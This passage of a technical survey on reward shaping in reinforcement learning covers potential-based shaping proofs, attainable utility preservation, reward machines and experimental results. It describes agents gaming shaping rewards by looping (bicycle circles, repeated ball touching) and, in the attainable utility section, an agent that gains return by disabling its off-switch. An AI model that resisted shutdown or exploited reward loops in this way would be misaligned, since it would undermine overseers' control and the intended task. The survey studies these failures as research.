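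Wu and Lin generated all the "human" data with a program that followed the norms they wanted the agent to learn. In the milk task, the simulated people wandered at random but avoided quiet babies and went to crying ones with 95% probability. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn norms from behaviour that clearly follows them, but not that records of real people contain the norms in usable form. The method also treats anything people hardly ever do as a violation, although some unusual actions are harmless or even admirable.

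Ethics shaping isn't a state score, because its reward depends on the action as well as the state. The reward also changes during training as the agent's policy changes.

**Keeping options open.** *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the problem that designers often get the reward wrong at first. They can correct it later, but that won't help if an agent in a factory has already broken the equipment. Its method, attainable utility preservation, is meant to preserve the agent's ability to pursue other goals, since the correct goal may be among them.

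The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and acted in the best way afterwards. The penalty for an action is the total change in these returns compared with doing nothing (∅):

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward is then

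R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the base reward and λ sets how cautious the agent is. For a made-up example with two auxiliary rewards, suppose that an agent which does nothing could get returns of 10 and 6, and that pushing a crate into a corner would change them to 4 and 7. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7, and dividing it by 16 gives about 0.44. With λ at 0.67, the push costs about 0.29, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

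The auxiliary rewards in the experiments were random numbers, so they contained no information about crates, vases or people. Five random reward functions were enough for agents on small grids to learn to reach their goals without the side effects being tested for, such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes together with the ability to achieve others. Turner restated the method in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), again stressing that nobody had to specify what counts as a side effect. But on these grids the agent could learn a separate return for every state and action, which wouldn't be feasible in a real factory.

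If each state were scored by the total return still available in it, the score would drop whenever someone else broke a vase, even if the agent had no part in it. The score would also rise if the agent disabled its own off-switch, because an agent can achieve more if people can't switch it off. Turner and colleagues avoid the vase problem by comparing each action with inaction, and they count gains as well as losses so that disabling the switch is also penalized.

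The penalty for disabling the switch can still be far too small. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, the discount factor is 0.996, and shutdown is two steps away. The agent can expect a return of 250 if it disables the switch now, and 249 if it does nothing for one step and then disables it. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the real choice is between staying on and shutting down. The simplest version of the method failed a test of this kind. Turner and colleagues address this by using a model of the environment to compare the effects several steps ahead.

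The weight λ also has an upper limit. Reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every other option, so the agent incurred the full penalty and received 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

### When two principles conflict

In Pursuit, "stay close to the prey" and "stay apart from your partner" often lead to the same move. If a predator's partner is behind it, a step towards the prey also takes it away from the partner. The two principles conflict if the partner is on the far side of the prey.

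Suppose that all three are in one row, with the predator in column 6, the prey in column 10 and the partner in column 12. The predator's score is

Φ(s) = −w₁ × (distance to prey) + w₂ × (distance to partner)

The distances are 4 and 6. A step towards the prey reduces both by 1, so the score changes by w₁ − w₂. A step back increases both by 1 and changes the score by w₂ − w₁.

| Weight on prey (w₁) | Weight on partner (w₂) | Step towards prey | Step back |
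|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The score favours approaching all the way to the prey with the weights in the top row, and retreating to the wall with those in the bottom row. No choice of weights makes it favour a position in between here, because both distances change at the same constant rate.

A different shape does, such as one where separation counts only up to 4 cells and has a weight of 2, while proximity has a weight of 1. The predator can then approach as far as column 8 without lowering its separation score. One more step would gain 1 for proximity and lose 2 for separation, so an agent that maximised only this score would stop two cells short of the prey. With a separation weight of 0.5, it would go all the way to the prey. The base reward for catching the prey still counts, and how far the score can override it depends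 on the rule for awarding the score, which the next section explains.

Brys and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. Their predators earned a base reward of 1 for a catch, plus a reward for each score equal to its discounted change. In one condition, every score was rescaled to between 0 and 1, and in the other, distances stayed in cells and angles in radians. The table gives the average number of steps the predators needed to catch the prey at the end of 1,000 training episodes.

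| Shaping reward | Rescaled | Not rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 117 |
| Proximity | 90 | 452 |
| Angle | 110 | 111 |
| Separation | 102 | 1,257 |
| Weighted sum of all three | 94 | 103 |
| One of the three, chosen at each step | 88 | 88 |

The two versions of the shaping reward for separation differ only in scale, by a factor of 40. The smaller version helped slightly, but the larger one was disastrous because it outweighed the reward for a catch.

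The weighted sum gave the rescaled scores equal weights, and Brys and colleagues could not find weights that did better than proximity alone. They attributed this to using the same weights in every state. The method in the last row uses no weights. The agent learns a separate set of estimates for each of the three scores. Before each move, it uses a statistical test to find which set distinguishes most clearly between the available actions, then follows that set. This method did best in both conditions, and the scale made no difference to its final result.

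The agent's choices make sense as hunting tactics. It mostly used proximity when the prey was far away, separation at middle distances, and angle close to the prey, especially when both predators were on the same side. A teacher could write weights that vary in this way, but Brys and colleagues point out that this would be even harder than tuning a single set. A teacher who states the principles "approach", "spread out" and "surround" has probably not thought about when the agent should shift from one to the next.

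### Order and history

A state score can't express a rule about what happened earlier unless the state contains a record of it. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter that has to fly to a location q, take a photograph and return to its owner at p. If the state is only the quadcopter's position, no score works for the whole trip, because from the same position between p and q the quadcopter should fly towards q before taking the photograph and towards p afterwards.

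The usual solution is to enlarge the state. Here one extra fact is enough, namely whether the quadcopter has taken the photograph. If p and q are 10 metres apart, the teacher can use this score:

- before the photograph: −10 − (distance to q)
- after the photograph: −(distance to p)

The score starts at −20, rises to −10 as the quadcopter reaches q, and then rises to 0 on the way home. Three metres from q, on the line between q and home, the score is −13 on the way out and −7 on the way back.

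The milk task has the same problem. The robot's state is only its coordinates, so a hand-written score for each state could not distinguish a cell with a crying baby from the same cell after the robot had soothed the baby.

Adding such facts by hand becomes laborious as tasks get longer. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes a general tool for doing this. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages connected by arrows. An event such as "photograph taken" moves the machine from one stage to another, and each stage can have its own rewards. The agent sees the current stage as part of its state. Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, such as "patrol A and B in turn, but go to the charger if the battery is low". But they have a fixed number of stages, so they can't keep an unlimited count. They therefore can't express "return every tool you have ever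 borrowed" if there is no limit on the number of tools.

With the language of Jothimurugan and colleagues, the teacher doesn't even need to draw the diagram. The quadcopter's task, with an obstacle O to avoid and a limited amount of fuel, takes one line:

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)

A program translates this line into a task monitor, which is like a reward machine but can also store numbers. For the quadcopter, the monitor records how close the craft came to q and to p, as well as its smallest distance from the obstacle and its lowest fuel level so far. The reward at the end is the smallest of these scores, so one near-collision lowers it even if the rest of the flight was perfect. Agents trained this way completed each task in the researchers' benchmark at least 97% of the time. The teacher still had to know the right sequence of subtasks, so this is closer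 to giving a plan than a single principle.

### The choice and manner of actions

A state score depends on where an action leads, so two actions that lead to the same state get the same score. A designer who wants a robot to close doors gently can't express that with a score based only on whether the door is shut. If the state includes the door's speed, the score can penalize a high speed just before the door closes. Designers can express many preferences about how an action is done this way, as long as they include the right quantities in the state.

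Other principles are about which action to choose. Devlin and colleagues could write "spread out" as a score for each state, but they scored pairs of states and actions for "one player tackles and the others mark", which describes what the players choose to do. Brys and Taylor do the same for the cart and pole, with a score of 1 for moving the cart in the direction the pole is leaning and 0 for any other move.

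Brys and Taylor warn that scoring actions can discourage the behaviour the scores were meant to encourage, if the agent receives them as discounted changes. In their example, one action in one state has a score of 1 and everything else has 0. When the agent takes the favoured action, the score falls from 1 to 0 and the agent receives −1. The corresponding gain came one step earlier and went to the action that led to that state.

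### Sets of acceptable policies

Some desired behaviour cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Nearly all the rewards in this area are Markov, including both base and shaping rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes every policy in the set better than every policy outside it.

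The counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. For example, a cleaning robot might move between a kitchen and a bathroom with a red cloth and a blue cloth. Its owner doesn't mind which cloth it uses in which room, as long as it never uses the same one in both.

Let the rewards be *a* for red in the kitchen, *b* for blue in the kitchen, *c* for red in the bathroom and *d* for blue in the bathroom. The robot starts in the kitchen, so one round is worth the kitchen reward plus the discounted bathroom reward.

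| Kitchen | Bathroom | Acceptable? | Return for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | a + γd |
| Blue | Red | Yes | b + γc |
| Red | Red | No | a + γc |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + γd |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, their total would have to be higher, so no choice of the four numbers can achieve this. Later rounds repeat the same pattern and don't change the result. According to Abel and colleagues, the result also holds for any discount factor and for any way the actions move the agent between the two states.

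Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Always going north is acceptable, as is always going east, but mixing the two is not. A reward for single steps can't make that distinction.

The practical loss is often small. The robot's owner can reward using the red cloth in the kitchen and the blue one in the bathroom, which gives up only the other acceptable arrangement. Alternatively, the designer can add the last cloth used to the state and reward the robot for changing cloths. With the original state, a Markov reward can't express the owner's indifference between the two arrangements.

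Abel and colleagues also checked how common the problem is. They drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their efficient algorithm finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. A teacher who had both would hardly need to give general principles.

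A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A teacher who doesn't know where the agent will end up may therefore be unable to write one reward that works everywhere, even if the principle never changes. This qualifies the idea that a reward carries over to new environments better than a policy does.

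## When does a shaping reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A shaping reward leaves the best policies unchanged in any environment if it equals the discounted change in state score and every final state scores zero. Other shaping rewards may be harmless in a particular task, but some have led an agent to ride a bicycle in circles and a soccer robot to touch the ball repeatedly.

### Circles, loops and detours

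Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned extra reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected the reward on one half of each circle without losing any on the other. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, reported that the soccer problem mentioned earlier did occur: a robot kept touching the ball for the extra reward.

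*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides about the 1999 paper, gives a small version of the bicycle problem. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward and a move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 together. The example has no discount, so an agent that repeats the two moves for long enough can earn more than any reward for reaching the goal.

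The same thing can happen in the five-cell corridor. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, each cell's score is its number, and the agent is in cell 4, one step from the exit. The agent can leave or move back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever.

| Shaping reward | Return for leaving | Return for shuttling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| The score of each cell entered | 6 | 34.7 |
| 1 for each step forward, nothing for a step back | 2 | 4.7 |
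| Discounted change in score, with the exit scored 0 | −3 | −4 |

The return from shuttling is what one round trip earns divided by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, because each round trip is worth 0.81 times as much as the one before. Under the second rule in the table, a round trip earns 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, so the return is 6.6/0.19, or about 34.7. Under the third, it earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the return is about 4.7. With the discounted change, the step back earns 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3 and the step forward earns 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6. A round trip therefore earns −1.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.76, and the return is −4.

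Under the discounted change, leaving earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −3. The returns for leaving and for staying in the corridor are both 4 lower than without shaping, so leaving is still better by 1. Under the other two rules, staying is better.

Modern learning algorithms also fall into such loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a 9 by 9 grid divided by a line of wall or lava with a single gap. The agents saw only the 7 by 7 cells around them and earned base reward only at the goal. In one condition, they also earned a bonus whenever their straight-line distance to the goal fell, and lost nothing when it rose. None of the 20 runs learned the task, and nearly every test episode ended in a loop. In another condition, agents instead earned the discounted change in a score based on the same distance, and 17 of 20 runs learned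 the task.

Giving each bonus only once prevents endless loops, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route is best. For example, if the agent in cell 4 gets a single bonus of 1 for entering cell 3, its best plan is to step back for the bonus and then leave. This earns 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, compared with 1 for leaving at once.

### Why the discounted change is safe

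Ng and colleagues proved that adding the shaping reward F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the discounted change in the state score Φ, does not change which policies are best, as long as γ is the task's own discount factor.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a run. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, its three shaping rewards, discounted to the start, are:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
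- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The scores of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). A run of T steps gives

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

in the same way. If the run goes on forever, the first term shrinks to nothing, provided that γ is below 1 and the scores stay within fixed limits. If the run ends, the first term is zero because the final state scores zero. Either way, the agent's shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), and nothing it does after the start can change that.

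When outcomes are random, the total shaping reward is still the same for every run from a given starting state, and therefore so is the average. All policies lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen notes that nearly best policies therefore remain nearly best.

The proof also works for an agent that can't see the whole state. The original theorem is about policies that choose an action based on the full state, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the scores cancel on every run, whatever the agent could see when it acted.

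Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that loops can earn shaping reward. Suppose the score in the corridor is minus the distance to the exit, so cell 4 scores −1 and cell 3 scores −2. A round trip from cell 4 then earns −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19, and repeating it forever earns a discounted total of 1. An agent that leaves from cell 4 also earns a shaping reward of 1, because its score rises from −1 to 0, and it collects the base reward of 1 as well. Leaving therefore earns 2 in total, so the agent gains nothing by staying in the loop.

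One easily overlooked condition of the theorem is that the shaping reward must include the discount factor. If the teacher in the corridor example uses the plain change Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with cell numbers as scores and the exit scored 0, the steps back and forward earn −1 and 1. Shuttling forever is then worth (−1 + 0.9)/0.19, or about −0.5, while leaving is still worth −3. The agent would stay in the corridor because staying postpones the loss of the score of 4. The rewards that AI models wrote for the experiments in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* lacked this discount correction, among other things, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

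For tasks without a discount, Klassen adds the condition that every policy must eventually reach a final state, after which there are no more rewards. The corridor would not meet this condition, because an agent can move back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever. With γ equal to 1, the first term of the sum would then keep switching between the scores of those two cells instead of shrinking.

The theorem is also only about which policies are best. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will find one of them, or how quickly.

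### Why no other form is always safe

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward other than the discounted change may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). A designer can always multiply every reward by the same positive number as well, because this doesn't change how the policies rank.

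Suppose two routes lead from the same state to the same final state, and the agent's total shaping reward is 0.2 higher on the first. In a task where the second route earns 0.1 more base reward, the shaping would make the agent choose the wrong route. A shaping reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment must therefore have the same total on all routes from a given state.

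Call this total G(s). The agent earns F(s, s′) on its first step and G(s′) from then on, discounted by one step, so

G(s) = F(s, s′) + γG(s′)

If we define the score as Φ(s) = −G(s), this becomes F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Any shaping reward that is safe everywhere is therefore the discounted change in some score.

Some other shaping rewards are harmless too. In the corridor, the agent will still leave if the bonus for a step forward is below about 0.27. But the limit depends on the task, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it drops to about 0.02. A designer who doesn't know the environment well enough to choose a safe bonus needs to use the discounted change.

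The result also applies only to rewards that depend on a single step. Rewards that depend on earlier events can take other forms that leave the best policies unchanged. The discounted change adds γΦ(s′) when the agent enters s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later, so the two amounts cancel after discounting. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that allows the subtraction to come later. It is meant for novelty bonuses, which encourage an agent to explore unfamiliar states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the method could give a bonus of 1 and subtract 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, three steps later. The best policies stay the same if the method cancels every bonus in full by the end of the episode and never subtracts one before the agent receives it.

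### Why final states must score zero

If a final state has a nonzero score, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the agent's return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where and when to finish.

Suppose cell 4 of the corridor has a second door, which ends the episode with no base reward, and the teacher has mistakenly given this door a score of 9. The exit has its usual score of 5.

| Way out of cell 4 | Base reward | Return if final scores are kept | Return if final scores are zero |
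|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5 | −3 |
| Worthless door | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 4 = 4.1 | −4 |

The agent takes the worthless door if the final states keep their scores, and the exit if they don't.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with the same structure. One final state earns 100 and has a score of 10, and a second earns nothing and has a score of 1,000. The agent prefers the second state whenever the discount factor is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Ng and colleagues had dealt with shaping rewards for actions taken in a goal state, but not with the goal's own score, which affects the reward for entering it.

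Giving no shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had earlier suggested, doesn't work. The sum then stops one step sooner, at γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1}) − Φ(s₀), so the agent's return depends on the score of the last state before the end. A teacher could mislead the agent by giving a high score to the cell in front of the wrong door. Setting the final score to zero cancels, on the last step, whatever the agent has gained from rising scores or lost from falling ones.

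The condition matters even if there is only one way to finish. If the exit were the corridor's only door and scored −2, leaving cell 4 would be worth 1 − 1.8 − 4 = −4.8. Shuttling forever would still be worth −4, so the agent would never leave.

Time limits need the same care, because a run that is cut off also has a last state. Suppose that episodes in the corridor stop after ten steps and that the agent keeps the score of the cell it has reached. If it starts in cell 4 and shuttles until time runs out, it finishes in cell 4 with a return of 0.9¹⁰ × 4 − 4, or about −2.6, which is better than the −3 for leaving. Grześ counts the score as zero wherever a run stops, even if the same state keeps its usual score when the agent passes through it in another run. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the scores at their time limit, but this had little effect because after 324 steps with a discount factor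 of 0.99, only about 4% of the last score remains in the total.

Scoring final states at zero has an awkward side effect. Many teachers use minus the distance to the goal as the score, which is negative everywhere else. Every final state then has the highest possible score, including the ones that the agent should avoid. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, an agent halfway to the goal received about 0.5 in shaping reward for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The agent's total shaping reward is the same whether it dies or succeeds, so stepping into lava is never the best policy. But an agent that has only just started learning doesn't know this, and the early death rates rose:

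| Score used for shaping | Deaths with a 7 by 7 view | Deaths with a 5 by 5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 19% |
| Minus the shortest-path distance | 29% | 43% |
| Minus the straight-line distance | 53% | 58% |

The figures are shares of training episodes in the first 500,000 steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the score of the cells next to the lava. This can't penalize the fatal step, because lava has to score zero. It makes that step more rewarding, since the agent now starts it from a lower score. With this change, the agent died in 56% of episodes, about the same as with the straight-line distance alone. Designers can't rely on policy-invariant shaping to keep an agent safe during training.

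### Scores for actions and scores that change

In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the theorem to scores for pairs of states and actions, which allow a teacher to recommend actions directly. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The intermediate scores cancel as before and leave −Φ(s₀, a₀), but this remainder now depends on the agent's first action. A highly recommended action loses more than the others, which explains the problem that Brys and Taylor warned about.

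The solution is for the agent to add the score back when it chooses an action. In the corridor, suppose that "right" scores 1 and "left" scores 0 in every cell:

| Plan from cell 4 | Return with shaping | Score of the first action | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step right and leave | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Step left, then walk out | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

An agent that compared only the shaped returns would step left, against the teacher's advice. If it added the scores back, it would get the correct returns of 1 and 0.81 and step right.

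Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the scores may also change during training, for example because the teacher has learned more about the task. If Φₜ is the score in use at step t, the shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The agent receives a state's score on arrival and gives it back on departure. These happen at the same moment, so both use the same version of the score and still cancel. As usual, the scores must stay within fixed limits, and final states must score zero. According to Bahrpeyma, the result holds when the score depends only on time, or on a summary of past events that the designer can treat as part of the state. The guarantee is less clear when the score depends on the agent's own changing estimates. The proof then applies to a much larger problem in which the state includes the agent's memory, and does not establish that the best policies of the original task stay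 the same.

When several agents learn together, there may be no single best policy, so the aim is to preserve the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko, and independently Lu and colleagues, showed that the discounted change in score preserves them. Grześ points out that the scores of final states also matter here. In one game, two agents can finish with a reward of 10, 9 or −10, and no equilibrium ends in −10. If the final state worth −10 kept a high enough score, an equilibrium could end there.

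### Turning any reward into a potential

Many teachers would rather write a reward directly than express it as a change in score. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a score of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the score doesn't change, so without a discount the agent receives no shaping reward for following the advice.

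Their method therefore lets the expert write any reward R† and tries to find a score whose discounted change equals it. The agent learns this score as a second value function, in parallel with its usual estimates, using −R† as the reward. Once the second value function is accurate, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average. Moving the terms around gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the shaping reward is the one that the expert wanted.

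Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on the 20 by 20 grid where the expert rewards every step right or down. When the agent received this reward directly, it found a loop and got worse at reaching the goal over time. With the new method, it learned faster than an agent without advice. The method also did best on the cart-and-pole task. The direct reward did less harm in that task because the aim is to keep going as long as possible, and a loop can be a good way to do that.

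Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the method leaves the best policies unchanged if all the scores start at zero, since there is then nothing to add back. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, showed that this is true only for the agent's first choice. From any step t, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), which uses the score at that step and not the score at the start of training. The agent therefore has to add back the current score every time it chooses, unless the scores depend only on the state, in which case the remainder is the same for every action and can't affect the choice.

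Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the mistake on a grid of four cells, with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration, but the corrected version did.

With the correction, however, an agent whose expert rewarded moves towards the goal learned more slowly than one without any advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to changes in the scores. If the advice is always positive, the second value function becomes more and more negative. The agent then adds back the latest score, which is lower than the one it subtracted earlier, and the difference counts against the recommended action.

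Their alternative, called policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary estimates Q from the base reward and learns Φ separately from the advice. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that, the advice has no influence, so the agent can learn the best policy whatever the expert recommended. With PIES, the agent recovered from the bad advice on the small grid and learned faster with good advice on all three test tasks.

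These results make PIES look somewhat easier to use than it is, because Behboudian and colleagues chose how quickly the weight should fall according to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the weight reached zero after about 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. Setting the speed this way requires knowing which advice is bad, and someone who knew that could ignore the bad advice altogether. A slower decline should still give the right policy in the end, but the agent would follow the bad advice for longer.

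### What survives in modern training systems

The proofs compare policies in an idealised task and leave out components that modern systems add. Bahrpeyma examines which guarantees still apply to these systems. Most of the difficulties come from scores that change during training.

One example is the replay buffer, a store of past steps that the agent reuses for training. A stored shaping reward stays correct if the score is fixed, but it may be out of date if the score changes, and updating it carelessly can break the guarantee. Suppose the teacher doubles all the scores in the corridor after the agent has stored a step in each direction between cells 3 and 4.

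| Shaping reward | From cell 3 to cell 4 | From cell 4 to cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Old scores for both cells | 0.6 | −1.3 |
| New scores for both cells | 1.2 | −2.6 |
| New score on arrival, old score on departure | 4.2 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the agent gains in both directions, so shuttling looks profitable again.

Bahrpeyma discusses several ways to avoid this mixture, and all of them have drawbacks:

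- If the system keeps both old scores, each stored reward is the one that the agent really received. But the agent then learns from a mixture of rewards based on different versions of the score, so its estimates have to follow a moving target.
- If the system recalculates both scores, the original theorem for fixed scores applies at that moment. The next update creates a different problem, and the agent ends up working on a series of problems instead of one.
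- If the system changes the score only occasionally and empties the buffer each time, it mostly avoids both difficulties, but it throws away data.

Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options. Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience don't have this storage problem, but their learning target still shifts when the score changes.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a system that learns a score from a vision language model's preferences. The system regularly updates the score and recalculates the rewards in the replay buffer. The paper cites Devlin and Kudenko's result to claim that the best policies stay the same throughout. Bahrpeyma could not tell from the description whether the system updates only the score of the state the agent arrives in or also the score of the state it left. Updating only the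 arrival score would break the guarantee. Updating both would give a series of fixed-score problems, which Devlin and Kudenko's theorem does not describe. Bahrpeyma treats the claim as unverified but not disproved.

Some methods take the score from a learned critic, the part of the system (usually a neural network) that estimates the agent's future return. The critic then learns from rewards that depend on its own output, so an error can feed back into its training. Researchers have analysed this loop for small problems where a table holds every estimate, but Bahrpeyma notes that the results don't cover neural networks. A learned score also won't automatically be zero in final states, so the designer has to set it to zero there.

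Many systems also normalise rewards, dividing them by a running estimate of their typical size. Dividing by a fixed number would be harmless, but a running estimate changes, so the agent may receive a state's score divided by one number and give it back divided by another, and the two no longer cancel exactly. Bahrpeyma adds that normalising the combined reward can change how much the shaping counts relative to the task. Designers can at least track the shaping and task rewards separately.

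Even a fixed score can cause problems in such a system. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a version of their task with a wall instead of lava, giving the agent a 5 by 5 view and a score based on the shortest path. Three of the ten runs with shaping went round in loops and never learned to reach the goal, while all ten runs without shaping learned to reach it. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time earned more than one that reached the goal (about 2.6 against 2.1) if later rewards count in full. Discounting later rewards reverses this order, as the theorem requires.

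Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the failures came from the small positive reward that an agent receives for standing still when its score is negative. They added 1 to the score of every state except the final ones, which turned this reward into a small penalty, but two of ten new runs still failed. They suggest two other possible causes but haven't tested them. With such a small view, the critic may be unable to estimate returns that depend on the agent's position in the whole grid, or the normalisation may have made the shaping reward too large or too small.

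## How much does it speed up learning?

Shaping can speed up learning a great deal if the score leads the agent along a workable route and its numbers suit the learner. In experiments, some agents have mastered tasks that they failed to learn without it, but others have gained nothing or learned more slowly. The invariance theorem can't be used to predict which will happen because, as Bahrpeyma points out, it shows only that shaping is safe.

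### The ideal score

The best score a teacher could give is the value function of the best policy. In the five-cell corridor, that means scores of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 1 to 4, and 0 for the exit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the base reward plus the discounted change in score is then:

| Cell | Step right | Step left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.073 (into the wall) |
| 2 | 0 | −0.154 |
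| 3 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 0 (out of the exit) | −0.19 |

For example, stepping back from cell 3 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The best action earns zero in every cell and the other action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. As Klassen notes, every state then has a value of zero, so the agent has nothing to learn about the distant future.

In practice, a teacher can only supply a rough version of these values.

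### A first guess that experience overwrites

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that each keep a table of estimates, using a fixed score for each state. One learner starts with every estimate at zero and receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the base reward, but each of its estimates starts at the score of the state. The paper shows that if both go through the same steps, they always change their estimates by the same amounts.

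Suppose each cell's score is its number and both learners step from cell 2 to cell 3. The first learner's estimate is 0 and it receives a shaping reward of 0.7, so its error is 0.7. The second learner's estimate is 2 and the next state has a discounted value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so its error is also 0.7. The second learner's estimates stay higher, but by the same amount for both actions in a cell. The two learners therefore make the same choices under any rule that depends only on the differences between estimates, as nearly all the usual rules do.

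The teacher's score is thus a first guess at the value of each state, and experience gradually overwrites it. A bad guess takes time to correct. Wiewiora warns that estimates that start too low can slow learning especially badly, because the time the agent needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates start too high, each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it tries something new. In environments without randomness, it then finds the goal in polynomial time.

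If the agent keeps its estimates in a table, the designer can enter the scores as starting estimates and leave out the shaping reward. A neural network has no table to fill in, so shaping is still useful for networks. But it can have little effect in systems with a critic. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that once the critic has learned to subtract the score from its estimates, the agent's training signal is the same as without shaping, as long as the system doesn't normalise rewards.

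Even a perfect score for each state may not help an algorithm with a critic. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained agents to act as a broker in a simulated market where the best strategy is known exactly. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm with a critic, and used the exact value function as the score. The average payoff rose by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of five training runs improved. The networks could represent the best strategy, since they could learn it from examples, but the critics could not reliably rank similar trades.

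### How far ahead the agent has to look

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) explains the benefit of shaping through the reward horizon, which is the number of steps an agent has to look ahead to tell from the rewards which action is best. Without shaping, the horizon in the corridor is 4, because an agent in cell 1 sees no reward until its fourth step. In a corridor of a hundred cells, it would be 99. Using the value function as the score reduces the horizon to 1 in both corridors.

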